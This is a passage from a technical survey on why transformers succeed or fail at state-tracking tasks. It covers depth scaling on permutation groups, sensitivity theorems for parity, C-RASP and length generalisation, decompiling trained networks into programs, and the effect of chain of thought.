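Merrill and Sabharwal instead fixed the depth and measured how long a list the network could handle. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers and vectors of 512 numbers on 100 million lists from A5. Training directly on long lists failed. They suspect that until a network gets the early positions right, the labels at later positions only add noise. They therefore started with lists of two elements and repeatedly doubled the length. For each network, they recorded the last position with at least 95% accuracy and kept the best run at each depth.

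The number of layers d and the length n fit the line

d = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8,

which explains 93% of the variation (r² = 0.93). The line gives 23 shuffles for six layers, 55 for twelve and 313 for 24, so each extra layer lengthens the list by about 15%. The networks handled many more shuffles than they had layers, which rules out an algorithm that composes one shuffle per layer. The case for exponential growth is weaker, because the depths span only a factor of four and a quadratic curve might fit almost as well.

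Merrill and Sabharwal also varied the width w of the vectors from 128 to 1,024 in networks with six layers. There the relation was

n = 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7,

so doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. If both lines held further out, handling 100 shuffles would take either about 16 layers at width 512 or six layers at a width of about 840,000. The second number is far outside the measured range, but it shows how much cheaper depth is than width on this task. Theory requires only that the width grow faster than any polynomial, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ. Four widths can't show whether the true growth is exponential.

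### Cutoffs near 8, 30 and 110

*Ceiling of a Task* reports a similar experiment with transformers of two, four and eight layers, again with vectors of 512 numbers. Separate networks were trained for input lengths from 8 to 256, mostly with three random seeds each, and each network was tested on 10,000 new lists. Each network answered in a single forward pass, and during training it received the correct running product at every position.

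The tracked prefix is the longest initial stretch of the list on which accuracy is at least 90% at every position. On A5, it was about 8 positions long for two-layer networks, regardless of input length. It levelled off at about 30 for four layers and reached about 110 for eight. Unfamiliar positions can't explain these cutoffs, because each network was tested on lists of the same length as those it had trained on. A lack of intermediate labels can't explain them either.

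The following table compares these results with Merrill and Sabharwal's line and with a tree that joins blocks in pairs:

| Layers | Tree of pairs | Tracked prefix in *Ceiling of a Task* | Merrill and Sabharwal's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 8 | – |
| 4 | 16 | about 30 | – |
| 6 | 64 | – | 23 |
| 8 | 256 | about 110 | 31 |
| 12 | 4,096 | – | 55 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | – | 313 |

The shallow networks tracked more shuffles than a tree that combines them in pairs could at the same depth. Two layers of such a tree compose only four shuffles, so a two-layer network that tracks eight must combine more than two blocks in at least one layer or use another method. A tree that joins blocks three at a time would compose nine shuffles in two layers and, by the earlier estimate, would need only 625 hidden units.

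The tracked prefix grew by a factor of 3.75 from two layers to four, almost doubling with each layer. At that rate, eight-layer networks would track about 420 shuffles, more than enough to get all 128 positions right on the longest lists in the comparison. They tracked only about 110. Either the growth slows with depth or the deeper networks needed more training.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the comparison stops at length 128. Even the networks trained on Z60 did poorly at length 256, so He and colleagues concluded that the training at that length was too short and left it out. Only one of the remaining lengths is longer than 110, so the evidence that the tracked prefix levels off is good for two and four layers but comes from a single length for eight layers.

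In the same experiment, eight-layer networks trained on lists of 64 shuffles predicted the final product correctly 88.6% of the time, although networks of the same depth trained on longer lists tracked about 110 positions. Eight layers were evidently enough for 64 shuffles, so the remaining errors must come from training rather than insufficient depth, perhaps because one poor run lowered the average.

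Training also seems to explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. They used the same group and the same width, but Merrill and Sabharwal's line predicts that 110 permutations need about 17 layers, while the networks in *Ceiling of a Task* needed eight. The accuracy thresholds, 95% and 90%, are too similar to explain the difference. Li and colleagues' 12-layer networks were almost perfect on 100 permutations from S5, although the line predicts a limit of only 55 for that depth. Their networks were wider, and most had first trained on ordinary text.

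A measured relation between depth and input length therefore depends on training as well as architecture. A researcher can't use it to reject a claim about a different network, but can reject a claim that a network runs an algorithm with more steps than the network has layers.

### What remains after exact tracking fails

When a tree-like computation runs out of layers on A5, its accuracy can fall from nearly perfect to chance within a short stretch of the list, because missing even one uniformly random shuffle leaves all 60 final arrangements equally likely. In a story where most events don't affect the object in question, missing a few early ones would usually reduce accuracy less.

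On groups with a commutative part, networks can still do better than chance. At length 128, four-layer networks were exactly as accurate as counting alone would allow. On Z60, where counting determines the whole product, they still solved the task. On A4 × Z5 they were right a quarter of the time, and on A5 they were at chance.

The A4 × Z5 result has the best supporting evidence. Counting narrows the product to one of 15 classes of four elements each. From position 16 onward, six networks trained at lengths 64 and 128 predicted the correct class 99.9% to 100% of the time but the correct element only 24.9% to 25.1% of the time. They therefore computed the class but did no better than chance within it, even though a constant-depth circuit can reach 100% accuracy on this group.

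These networks may even have composed fewer elements exactly than the A5 networks. Four-layer networks tracked about 30 positions on A5, but their accuracy on A4 × Z5 was a quarter throughout the list. Both groups have 60 elements, so the same tree should fit either group. The easy partial answer seems to have kept the networks from learning the tree. In contrast, Merrill and colleagues' networks did at least as well on A4 × Z5 as on A5 at any given depth. Their training data always included all 3,600 pairs of elements, which may have helped the networks learn the multiplication table.

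On S5, only some networks learned the partial answer. He and colleagues counted how many found the parity of the final arrangement:

| Input length | Networks that learned parity |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 of 3 |
| 32 | 6 of 8 |
| 64 | 5 of 8 |
| 128 | 8 of 8 |
| 256 | 0 of 3 |

Knowing the parity raises the expected number of correct answers in 10,000 tests from 83 to 167. Networks that had learned it scored between 146 and 200, and the others between 68 and 96. Both groups would look like failures on an ordinary accuracy chart, so experimenters have to score the parity separately to see the difference.

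### Running out of data before running out of layers

A list can also be too long for the available training data even when the network is deep enough for it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data a network needs to learn a state-tracking task at all. The main task was addition modulo m, which corresponds to a counter with m states. In theory, a one-layer transformer can do this for any fixed modulus, so the circuit bound is not an obstacle.

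One study compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, including a one-layer LSTM. For each task, it searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 runs succeed on new lists. Each run could make up to 250,000 updates, enough to train on 16 million lists once each. The study took over 200,000 training runs.

These are some of the results for networks with a label at every position:

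| States | Longest list | Transformer, longest lists only | Transformer, all lengths | LSTM, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 121 | 313 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,200 | 11,700 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 528 | 671 | 153 |
| 5 | 20 | 9,200 | 2,000,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 30 | 20,800 | not learned | 47 |
| 20 | 5 | 2,600 | 4,500 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 21,900 | 190,900 | 934 |
| 20 | 20 | 85,300 | not learned | 870 |

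The amount of data the transformer needed rose steeply with both list length and number of states. The LSTM also needed more data for more states, but it needed fewer lists when the lists were longer. This makes sense if the LSTM learns one update rule, because a longer list has more labelled examples of that rule.

The transformer did even worse when the final sum was its only label. It learned parity for lists of up to 10 bits but not 20, and addition modulo 5 only for lists of up to five numbers. The LSTM learned parity for lists of up to 30 bits from 54 examples.

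To test whether a network uses one method for all lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N(2) + N(3) + … + N(L)) / N(joint).

N(n) is the number of lists needed to learn length n alone, and N(joint) is the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. κ should be about 1 if learning one length doesn't help the network learn the others, and well above 1 if a single rule works for all of them. For addition modulo 5 with lists of up to 10 numbers, κ was about 1 or lower for transformers. It was well above 1 for recurrent networks, whether they were given a label at every position or only the final answer. The same pattern held for S5.

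The table suggests that κ is even lower at length 20, below 0.1. Learning that length alone took 9,200 lists, and shorter lengths presumably took fewer, so nineteen separate networks would need at most about 175,000 lists. One network for all lengths needed two million. Part of the gap arises because only one in 19 mixed lists has the full length, which leaves relatively few labels for the last position. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because 175,000 mixed lists would already include about 9,200 of full length.

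Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. This conclusion needs qualifying when every position has a label. A transformer that reads only earlier tokens makes the same first ten predictions whether a list ends after ten numbers or continues to twenty, provided the list starts at the same position. Its method therefore can't depend on the total length. The results suggest instead that learning to answer at one position helps little at other positions.

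The transformers also failed on lists twice as long as any in training, never scoring above 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM with a label at every position scored 1.00 for all counters with up to 20 states. Across models and tasks, a high sharing factor was associated with success on longer lists.

### Four behaviours and the evidence for each

These experiments show four kinds of behaviour, and one network can show several on the same list. A network's accuracy at the last position often isn't enough to identify which behaviour produced it.

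| Behaviour | Pattern in the answers | Evidence from inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact composition up to a cutoff | nearly perfect, then a sharp fall, which comes later in deeper networks | probing and patching by Li and colleagues; none for the measured cutoffs on A5 |
| Partial answer from counts | correct class, with a guess inside it | parity probes and attention scores by Li and colleagues; none for A4 × Z5 |
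| Solutions specific to a length or position | success at trained lengths, chance beyond them, little benefit from data at other lengths | none |
| Guessing | chance at every length | one linear probe for parity on S5 |

Measuring accuracy at each position distinguishes the first behaviour from guessing. A four-layer network on A5 is at chance after 128 shuffles, but it gets roughly the first 30 positions right, while a network that has learned nothing fails much earlier.

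Experiments with A5 can't show whether a network counts, so experimenters need a group such as S5 or A4 × Z5, where they can score the class and the exact element separately. They can also rearrange the earlier elements, as Zhang and Li did.

A network can guess because training failed, even at lengths well within its depth. He and colleagues also trained networks with only the final answer as a target. Average accuracy was within 0.0012 of chance on all four groups at every length, including Z60 at length 8, which networks trained with a label at every position solved.

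On S5, a linear probe for parity was right only 47% to 53% of the time, so the network did not seem to have computed the parity and then failed to use it. The parity could still have been encoded nonlinearly, but a network trained to output only the parity also did no better than chance, and neither training for 120,000 updates nor training on parity first helped. All of these results are for lengths from 16 to 64.

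The case for length-specific solutions is the weakest, because it relies on how much data the networks needed and how they failed on longer lists. A network that composes elements in a tree could produce part of the same pattern, since lists of up to eight elements train only the first three rounds of pairwise composition and the network would have to learn a fourth from longer lists. To show that a network uses separate solutions, experimenters would have to find the components that matter at one position and test whether removing them leaves performance at other positions intact.

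The internal evidence on exact composition comes from networks that were deep enough for their training lists. The tree account also predicts what a shallower network should contain beyond its cutoff. In a four-layer network, the vectors at position 100 should hold the product of a recent block of perhaps 16 to 30 shuffles. The network's answers wouldn't show this, because the block's product alone gives no information about the final arrangement and training penalises confident errors. A probe trained to read the product of the last 16 shuffles could test the prediction, and patching could then show whether the network had computed that product from neighbouring blocks.

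## Tasks the bound permits and training misses

TC0 circuits can compute the parity of a bit string of any length and multiply any list of elements from the group A4 × Z5, yet transformers often fail to learn either task. The bound rules out some functions, but it doesn't indicate which of the remaining ones training will find.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, describe theories that either underestimate or overestimate how hard a task is for transformers to learn. Parity has a simple circuit with majority gates and a short FO(M) sentence, so the TC0 results make it look easy. Other results show that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, changing one of n bits changes the output at any other position by only O(1/n). This would explain why transformers have trouble with parity, but it also makes reporting the first bit of a string look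 hard, and transformers learn that task easily.

### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts finite-state tasks into four nested levels, which match the four kinds of assignment in its decomposition of monoids:

| Level | Example in code | Property of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | `let x = 4`, never changed again | after a real change, nothing leads back |
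| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | repeating an update soon has no further effect |
| Solvable | `x = x + 5` | updates may cycle, but every group they contain is solvable |
| General | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | no restriction |

A monoid is aperiodic if every element a has some n for which aⁿ = aⁿ⁺¹. Executing `x = 4` twice has the same effect as executing it once, so n = 1 works. No n works for adding 5 to a counter modulo 60, because the counter keeps cycling through 12 values.

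A monoid is r-trivial if no two different elements can each turn into the other through further updates. Overwriting a variable violates this condition, because its value can go from 4 to 2 and back to 4.

### Which level a transformer reaches

In a model whose positions read only earlier tokens, the first write to a variable is easier to find than the last. The network can mark the first write by checking, at each write, whether the same variable was written earlier. Every later position can then put all of its attention on the marked write. The network can't mark the last write this way, because that would require information from later tokens.

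It has to prefer recent positions to older ones instead. For averaging hard attention, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* does this by adding to each score a small term that increases with position. The scores must then distinguish n positions, which takes about log n bits. Precision therefore helps determine which level a transformer can reach:

| Bits per number | Attention | Finite-state tasks it can solve at every length |
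|---|---|---|
| Fixed | softmax | exactly the r-trivial ones under one model of arithmetic, and some further aperiodic ones under another |
| Fixed, except inside the attention sum ("mixed precision") | softmax | more than the r-trivial ones, but not all aperiodic ones |
| O(log n) | softmax | only solvable ones if TC0 ≠ NC1, and perhaps not all of them |
| O(log n) | averaging hard attention | exactly the solvable ones if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

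The first row depends on how the network adds numbers. With standard floating-point addition from left to right, fixed-precision attention can recognise some aperiodic languages that are not r-trivial. No fixed-precision transformer gets beyond the second level in any of the arithmetic models the paper compares.

The first two rows don't depend on TC0 and NC1 being different. Under the mixed-precision model, a transformer can't compute parity exactly at every length, or exactly track a variable that the input can overwrite at any time. Neither limit follows from the TC0 bound.

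### Training a network on each level

The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of synthetic tasks that cover the four levels. Each problem gives the starting values of 2 to 16 variables, followed by a list of assignments, and the goal is to find the final values. Each problem comes with one correct answer and four wrong ones.

To make the levels comparable, the researchers first generate a problem with swaps and constant assignments, then derive the easier versions from it. Suppose x is 4, y is 9, all values are modulo 100, and the next step is a swap:

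| Version | What replaces the swap |
|---|---|
| General | exchange x and y through a temporary variable |
| Solvable | add 5 to x, add 95 to y |
| Aperiodic | x = 9, y = 4 |
| R-trivial | x = 4, y = 9, the initial values |

The number of variables, the number of distinct values and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so differences in accuracy should come from the kind of update.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from random weights on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. They compared two kinds of transformer. One had rotary position embeddings, which rotate vectors by an angle that depends on position before attention compares them, and the other had no position embeddings.

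They also trained Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose state is a matrix S. For each token it computes a unit vector k, a value vector v and a strength β, and, leaving out its gate, replaces S by

(I − β·kkᵀ)·S + β·kvᵀ.

With β = 1, this overwrites what S holds in the direction k with v. With β = 2, the matrix in brackets is a reflection. For k = (1, −1)/√2, it exchanges two entries, so the network can swap them in one step. Some of the models could use β up to 2, and others only up to 1.

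| Model | Lower levels | General level |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position embeddings | learned r-trivial and aperiodic tasks well at trained lengths, worse as soon as lists got longer | not fully learned even at trained lengths |
| Transformer, rotary embeddings | the same, but accurate up to roughly ten times the trained length | not fully learned even at trained lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | perfect on all three, also on longer lists | perfect at trained lengths, worse immediately beyond |
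| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | perfect on all three, also on longer lists | perfect at trained lengths, accurate up to roughly ten times that |

Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like their recurrent parts. Models pretrained on ordinary text did worse than models trained directly.

The transformers' most informative failure was on r-trivial problems, where every assignment to a variable repeats its initial value, so the model only needs to find one of them. In theory, a fixed-precision transformer can solve these problems at every length, but the trained ones failed on long inputs. Even the lowest level of the hierarchy therefore overestimates what transformers learn to do at those lengths.

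Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 did better than expected on the solvable level. An earlier theorem says that such a network can't compute parity, but it assumes exact arithmetic. Take k = (−3, 4)/5 and β = 1. The matrix I − kkᵀ is then

(1/25) · [16 12; 12 9],

where the semicolon separates the rows. In exact arithmetic, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so it can't alternate between two states. Now let the network round every product to a multiple of 1/25. The state (9, 8)/25 becomes (10, 7)/25, because 5.76 and 3.84 round to 6 and 4, while 4.32 and 2.88 round to 4 and 3. The next step turns (10, 7)/25 back into (9, 8)/25. The network has become a parity counter through rounding alone. Whether the trained networks use anything like this is unknown, but a researcher who rejects a mechanism because exact arithmetic forbids it could be wrong about the real network.

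### Functions that change with every bit

Parity and majority are both outside AC0 and inside TC0, but transformers learn majority much more easily. Hahn and Rofin trace the difference to sensitivity, which measures how often changing one input symbol changes the answer. For a function f whose bits and answers are written as +1 and −1, the sensitivity at an input x is

s(x, f) = ¼ · Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))².

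Each flip that changes the answer contributes ¼ · 2² = 1, so the sum counts those flips. The average sensitivity is the mean of s over all 2ⁿ inputs. For 101 bits it is:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | n |
| Majority | about 8 | √n |
| First bit | 1 | constant |
| Mean of the bits | about 0.01 | 1/n |

Majority changes only when the vote is almost tied, which is rare on random inputs. Parity changes with every flip.

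A transformer gathers information from n positions by averaging, so in an even average, changing one bit shifts the result by an amount of order 1/n. To compute parity, the transformer has to turn this small shift into the opposite answer. Large weights can amplify the shift, and so can layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its entries and therefore magnifies differences when that spread is small.

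Hahn and Rofin call the product of these magnifications over all layers the blowup. They prove

C · E[blowup²] ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n·log n) − H/n,

where C depends on the size of the weights, E is the mean over random inputs and H is the number of heads. For parity, the right side grows roughly like √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification. For majority it stays bounded.

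The magnification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output after moving all the weights a small distance ρ in a random direction. (They leave out the position vectors.) For a transformer with ±1 answers, vectors of width d and L layers, with d > 12L, their main theorem states that

lim(ρ→0) liminf(n→∞) sharpness ≥ liminf(n→∞) (average sensitivity)/n − L·exp(−Ω(d)).

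The last term is negligible for wide networks, and for parity the first term on the right is 1. A network that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would also have a squared error of exactly 1. The change in the weights, however small, therefore destroys much of the parity computation once inputs are long enough. Majority's average sensitivity grows more slowly than n, so the theorem does not imply a similar loss for it.

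This helps explain why training may fail to find solutions that exist. David Chiang and Peter Cholak had built a transformer for parity by hand, but couldn't reach such a solution by gradient training. A small change to one parameter of the hand-built transformer greatly increased its error. The theorem shows that every transformer that computes parity is similarly sensitive to small parameter changes on long inputs.

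Experiments on shorter inputs are consistent with this. Hahn and Rofin trained encoders, which let every position read the whole input, on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the mean. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, average sharpness jumped exactly when the error fell to zero.

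In another experiment, networks trained on part of the table of values for a random function of ten bits filled in the missing entries with a less sensitive function than the original. New networks trained on these completed tables reached less sharp solutions than networks trained on the original tables, as the theory predicts.

StateBench measures sensitivity differently, as the share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. The median share is 0.08 for the two lower levels, 0.76 for solvable problems and 0.75 for general ones. Within the general level, more sensitive problems were harder. Sorting the training problems from least to most sensitive made almost no difference, apart from a weak improvement for transformers with rotary embeddings.

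Sensitivity is only part of the explanation. Solvable and general problems have nearly the same median sensitivity, but Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly only on the solvable ones. Transformers can also learn highly sensitive functions over a limited range. Some of Li and colleagues' permutation networks computed parity at all 100 positions, and He and colleagues' four-layer networks solved Z60 at length 128. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem concerns very long inputs, encoders with a single output, and the shape of the error surface, not the path that training takes across it. They leave open whether the theorem applies to models that read only earlier tokens.

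### Programs that can only count

Another way to tighten the bound is to restrict the language used to write a mechanism. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate attention and feed-forward steps. C-RASP, a small variant by Andy Yang and David Chiang, works almost entirely by counting. For each position i, a program can count the positions j ≤ i that satisfy some condition. It can compare sums of these counts, combine the results with AND, OR and NOT, and use them as conditions for further counts.

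For example, a program can check round brackets nested to any depth by the counting method described earlier. It marks every position by which more brackets have closed than opened, and accepts if it marks no positions and the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

C-RASP is a much tighter bound than TC0. For example, threshold circuits can compute parity, but no C-RASP program computes it at every input length. The circuits use one test for each odd number of ones, so they need more gates as the input grows. A C-RASP program can make a few such tests, but its length must be the same for all inputs. Other methods also fail because every finite-state language that C-RASP can express is aperiodic, and parity is not.

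C-RASP has the same power as mixed-precision transformers, so it also fails on overwriting. Every aperiodic task breaks down into layers of overwritable registers, and C-RASP programs can be stacked in the same way. If they could express one such register, stacking them would cover the entire second level, which C-RASP does not.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connect such programs to learning. Their idealised learner does the following for each length n:

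1. It considers transformers with room for n tokens.
2. It keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens.
3. It chooses one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

Complexity includes the numbers of layers, heads and bits, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone. The penalty discourages accidental attention between distant positions. The theorem concerns functions that a single "limit transformer", an idealised network with unlimited context and bounded precision, computes at all lengths. This network can use position only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even, and through distances up to a fixed maximum. For these functions, and no others, the learner's complexity stays bounded and its choices are correct up to length n once n is large enough.

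Bounded complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from, even as the networks grow. Each incorrect algorithm first fails at some particular input length, and the learner eventually sees inputs that long. Huang, Yang and colleagues also extend C-RASP with restricted information about position, and use the extension to show that many concrete tasks are among these functions.

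C-RASP with positions predicts experimental results better than TC0 does. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that a set of earlier test tasks all lie in TC0, but success on longer inputs varies between them, largely as C-RASP with positions predicts. The predicted failures include the persistent errors that transformers make on flip-flop tasks, where the model must recall the last value written.

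However, real training doesn't search all transformers or fit every short input. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for such questions and describes the guarantee as applying to a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs. The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be for any one network. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP programs in general, though exponential bounds exist for a finite-precision fragment. It still describes C-RASP as the most predictive theory of length generalisation available.

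### Extracting programs from trained networks

If networks that generalise to longer inputs do so by running short programs, it should be possible to read those programs from the weights. In work on decompiling transformers, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried this on small GPT-2-style networks with one, two or four layers. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

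Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a new dialect, D-RASP. The variables hold tokens, positions or averages of these, and each line computes attention scores, takes a weighted average, applies a function at each position, or adds to the output. The translation is exact if a linear map can replace every layer normalisation. But the program has a separate variable for each path through the network. A one-layer network with four heads that finds the most frequent symbol in a string becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer for the same task becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

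The second step simplifies the program. The researchers train a gate for each connection, with a penalty for keeping it open, so that connections with little effect on the output drop out. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to three lines, which average all tokens into a histogram and output the symbol with the largest share.

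A simplified program counts as faithful if it matches the network's prediction at every graded position on at least 90% of random inputs, including inputs longer than those used in training. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues chose the 90% threshold by common sense.

Some of the programs match algorithms that theorists had proposed. To copy a string without repeated tokens, the network first records the preceding token at each position. It then finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one and outputs the token there. After writing 23 in a copy of "14 23 6 9", it outputs 6, because 23 precedes 6 in the original. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head. It stops working when tokens repeat, because several positions may match, and no network learned to copy long random strings of two symbols.

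For round brackets with a depth of at most four, the program takes an even average over all tokens so far, including the marker at the start. It uses #( and #) for the numbers of brackets and #start for the number of start markers, which is always 1:

- another opening bracket may follow if #( − #) < 4·#start;
- a closing bracket may follow if #( > #);
- the string may end if #( = #).

Averaging gives the program each symbol's share of the input instead of its count, so the program needs the start marker's share as a unit. After four opening brackets and no closing brackets, the marker's share is 1/5 and the opening brackets' share is 4/5. The opening share minus the closing share is four times the marker's share, so the depth is at its limit of four and a fifth opening bracket is not allowed.

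### When extraction fails

For each task, the researchers kept the network that did best on longer inputs, plus some others for comparison. A network had to reach 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens to count as generalising:

| Tasks | Best network generalised | Of these, program extracted | Best network did not generalise | Of these, program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
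| 17 finite-state languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The networks failed on three algorithmic tasks, namely parity, binary addition and copying with repeated symbols. The best parity network was right on 93.9% of inputs in the training range and 63.2% of the longest inputs. The three languages that the networks failed on also require counting modulo a number. In one, the number of zeros minus the number of ones must be divisible by 3.

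Networks could handle some modular counting. They generalised perfectly to strings made up only of an even number of a's, although this language is outside the aperiodic level. The answer depends only on the string's length, so position embeddings that distinguish odd from even positions are enough. In a parity problem, the answer depends on how many of the bits are ones, which the positions don't reveal. A researcher applying the hierarchy to a model therefore needs to know how the model encodes positions.

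A network may have a simple algorithm even if attempts to extract a program from it fail. In all five languages where extraction failed on a generalising network, the reason was that no linear map could replace layer normalisation closely enough. One of the five consists of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, which is the overwriting task again. No C-RASP program without positions solves it at every length, yet a one-layer network was right on all the test strings. If long runs of 2s were rare in the tests, looking back a short distance would have been enough, but we can't tell from the extraction whether the network did this.

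The match between generalisation and extraction also weakens when the random seed varies. In ten runs on three interleaved majority problems, no network generalised, but two yielded programs. In ten runs on copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested whether poor performance on long inputs made some networks unreadable. They took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that, and required the program to match them only on the short inputs, which made three of them readable. The others remained unreadable even where they made almost no mistakes, so high accuracy over a limited range may come from a mechanism with no short description in this language.

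### Rejecting a mechanism with a tighter bound

The tighter results rest on different assumptions, and only some of them can reject a mechanism outright:

| Result | What it assumes | What a researcher can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | a fixed number of bits and a specified way of rounding | exact modular counting from the tokens, at every length |
| Mixed precision, or C-RASP | fixed precision outside the attention sum, no position embeddings | exact modular counting and exact overwriting, at every length |
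| Log precision | TC0 ≠ NC1 | exact tracking of non-solvable updates, at every length |
| Sensitivity theorem | an encoder much wider than it is deep, and very long inputs | the claim that an exact parity computation tolerates small random changes to the weights |
| Length-generalisation theorem | a learner that fits all short inputs and minimises complexity | no mechanism in a single trained network, but it predicts which tasks should generalise |
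| Program extraction | replaceable layer normalisation and 90% agreement | a proposed program that disagrees with the network too often |

Without position embeddings, a transformer with fixed or mixed precision cannot compute parity exactly at every length, while log precision allows it. A researcher therefore has to defend an assumption about arithmetic precision before using it to reject a claim that such a transformer computes parity exactly at every length.

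The sensitivity theorem suggests a test that doesn't depend on this choice. One can add small random changes to the weights and measure the network's accuracy on lists of increasing length. A network that computes exact parity should tolerate only smaller and smaller changes as the lists grow. If the changes hardly affect accuracy on long lists, the researcher should check whether the test inputs allow an easier rule, for instance because the number of ones varies too little.

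## What changes when the model can write a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the tokens that a model writes and reads back before it answers. A 12-layer transformer can't apply 100 shuffles one per layer, but it can apply one per token in its chain of thought. It reads the list of shuffles and writes a token for the arrangement after the first shuffle. Then it reads the list and that token, writes the arrangement after the second shuffle, and so on through the last shuffle.

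Within one forward pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. When the model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the last layer becomes input to the first. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can therefore send information through up to L·(T + 1) layers in succession. With 12 layers and 99 tokens, the maximum is 1,200 layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof converts one forward pass into a circuit of constant depth. A chain of thought needs one such circuit per pass, each feeding the next, so the total depth grows with the number of tokens. If the number of passes is fixed, the total depth is still constant and the model stays in TC0, but the proof no longer applies when the chain grows with the length of the input.

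### How long the chain has to be

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that chains of logarithmic length don't take a transformer out of AC0 at constant precision, or out of TC0 at log precision, because the number of possible chains grows only polynomially with input length. Suppose a model reads n = 1,024 shuffles and then writes log2 n = 10 tokens, each naming one of the 60 elements of A5. There are 60^10 possible chains, or about 6 × 10^17. This is about n^5.9, and the exponent stays the same as n grows.

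A circuit can therefore test all possible chains in parallel. For each one, it checks at every token whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. If the model always writes its most probable token, exactly one chain passes every check. The circuit takes the answer that follows that chain, and its total depth doesn't grow with n.

Repeating layers is more powerful than writing the same number of tokens. Repeating a block of layers about log n times is enough to track five cups, because each repetition passes on a whole vector at every position, while a written token passes on only one choice from a fixed vocabulary.

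A chain of n tokens is enough to track five cups through n shuffles, or to solve any other finite-state task on an input of length n. For the cups, each forward pass only has to find the last arrangement and the next shuffle, then look up the resulting arrangement in a table of 14,400 entries (120 arrangements × 120 shuffles).

More generally, Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T tokens of chain of thought can compute any function that has a circuit with T gates, using constant precision and vectors whose size grows with log n. The model could write the output of one gate per token. For "(x1 and x2) and (x3 and x4)", it would write the values of the two brackets and then the value of the whole formula.

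| Tokens in the chain | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | only functions in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | only functions in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | every finite-state task, including five cups |
| Polynomial in n | every function that has polynomial-size circuits |

The last row covers evaluating arbitrary circuits and recognising a language whose grammar is part of the input. This result is non-uniform, so some of the model's parameters may have to change with the input length. If the parameters stay the same and an ordinary program can simulate each pass in polynomial time, a model with a polynomially long chain can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. *Ceiling of a Task* also credits Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that polynomially long chains solve problems that no single pass can.

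Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Without a chain of thought, the networks solved the last three tasks only when they were very deep, or not at all. With a chain of thought, they solved them once their depth passed a small threshold.

### Filler tokens

A model can also receive filler tokens, which are extra tokens whose content is fixed in advance, such as a row of dots. The model can process them all in the same forward pass because it doesn't have to compute anything before they appear. They add vectors to every layer without adding layers, so even a polynomial number of them leaves the model in TC0.

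The extra width from filler tokens can still help with a task that divides into many independent checks, because polynomial padding makes all of TC0 available. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that earlier experiments with filler and pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought, and argues that this can work only on tasks that allow parallel computation.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the groups Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5 in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. Transformers with pause tokens, a form of filler, stayed accurate on longer lists than standard transformers did, but they also failed as the lists grew.

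### One shuffle per written token

The same experiments included transformers that wrote out every intermediate state, as well as recurrent networks, the state-space models S4 and Mamba, and transformers with repeated layers or recurrent connections. All models had the same number of layers and vector size. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every state was right. The transformer that wrote out its states learned all three groups almost perfectly, on lists up to 100 times longer than its number of layers. An LSTM also succeeded, but the other transformers failed on long lists, even for A4 × Z5, whose word problem is in TC0.

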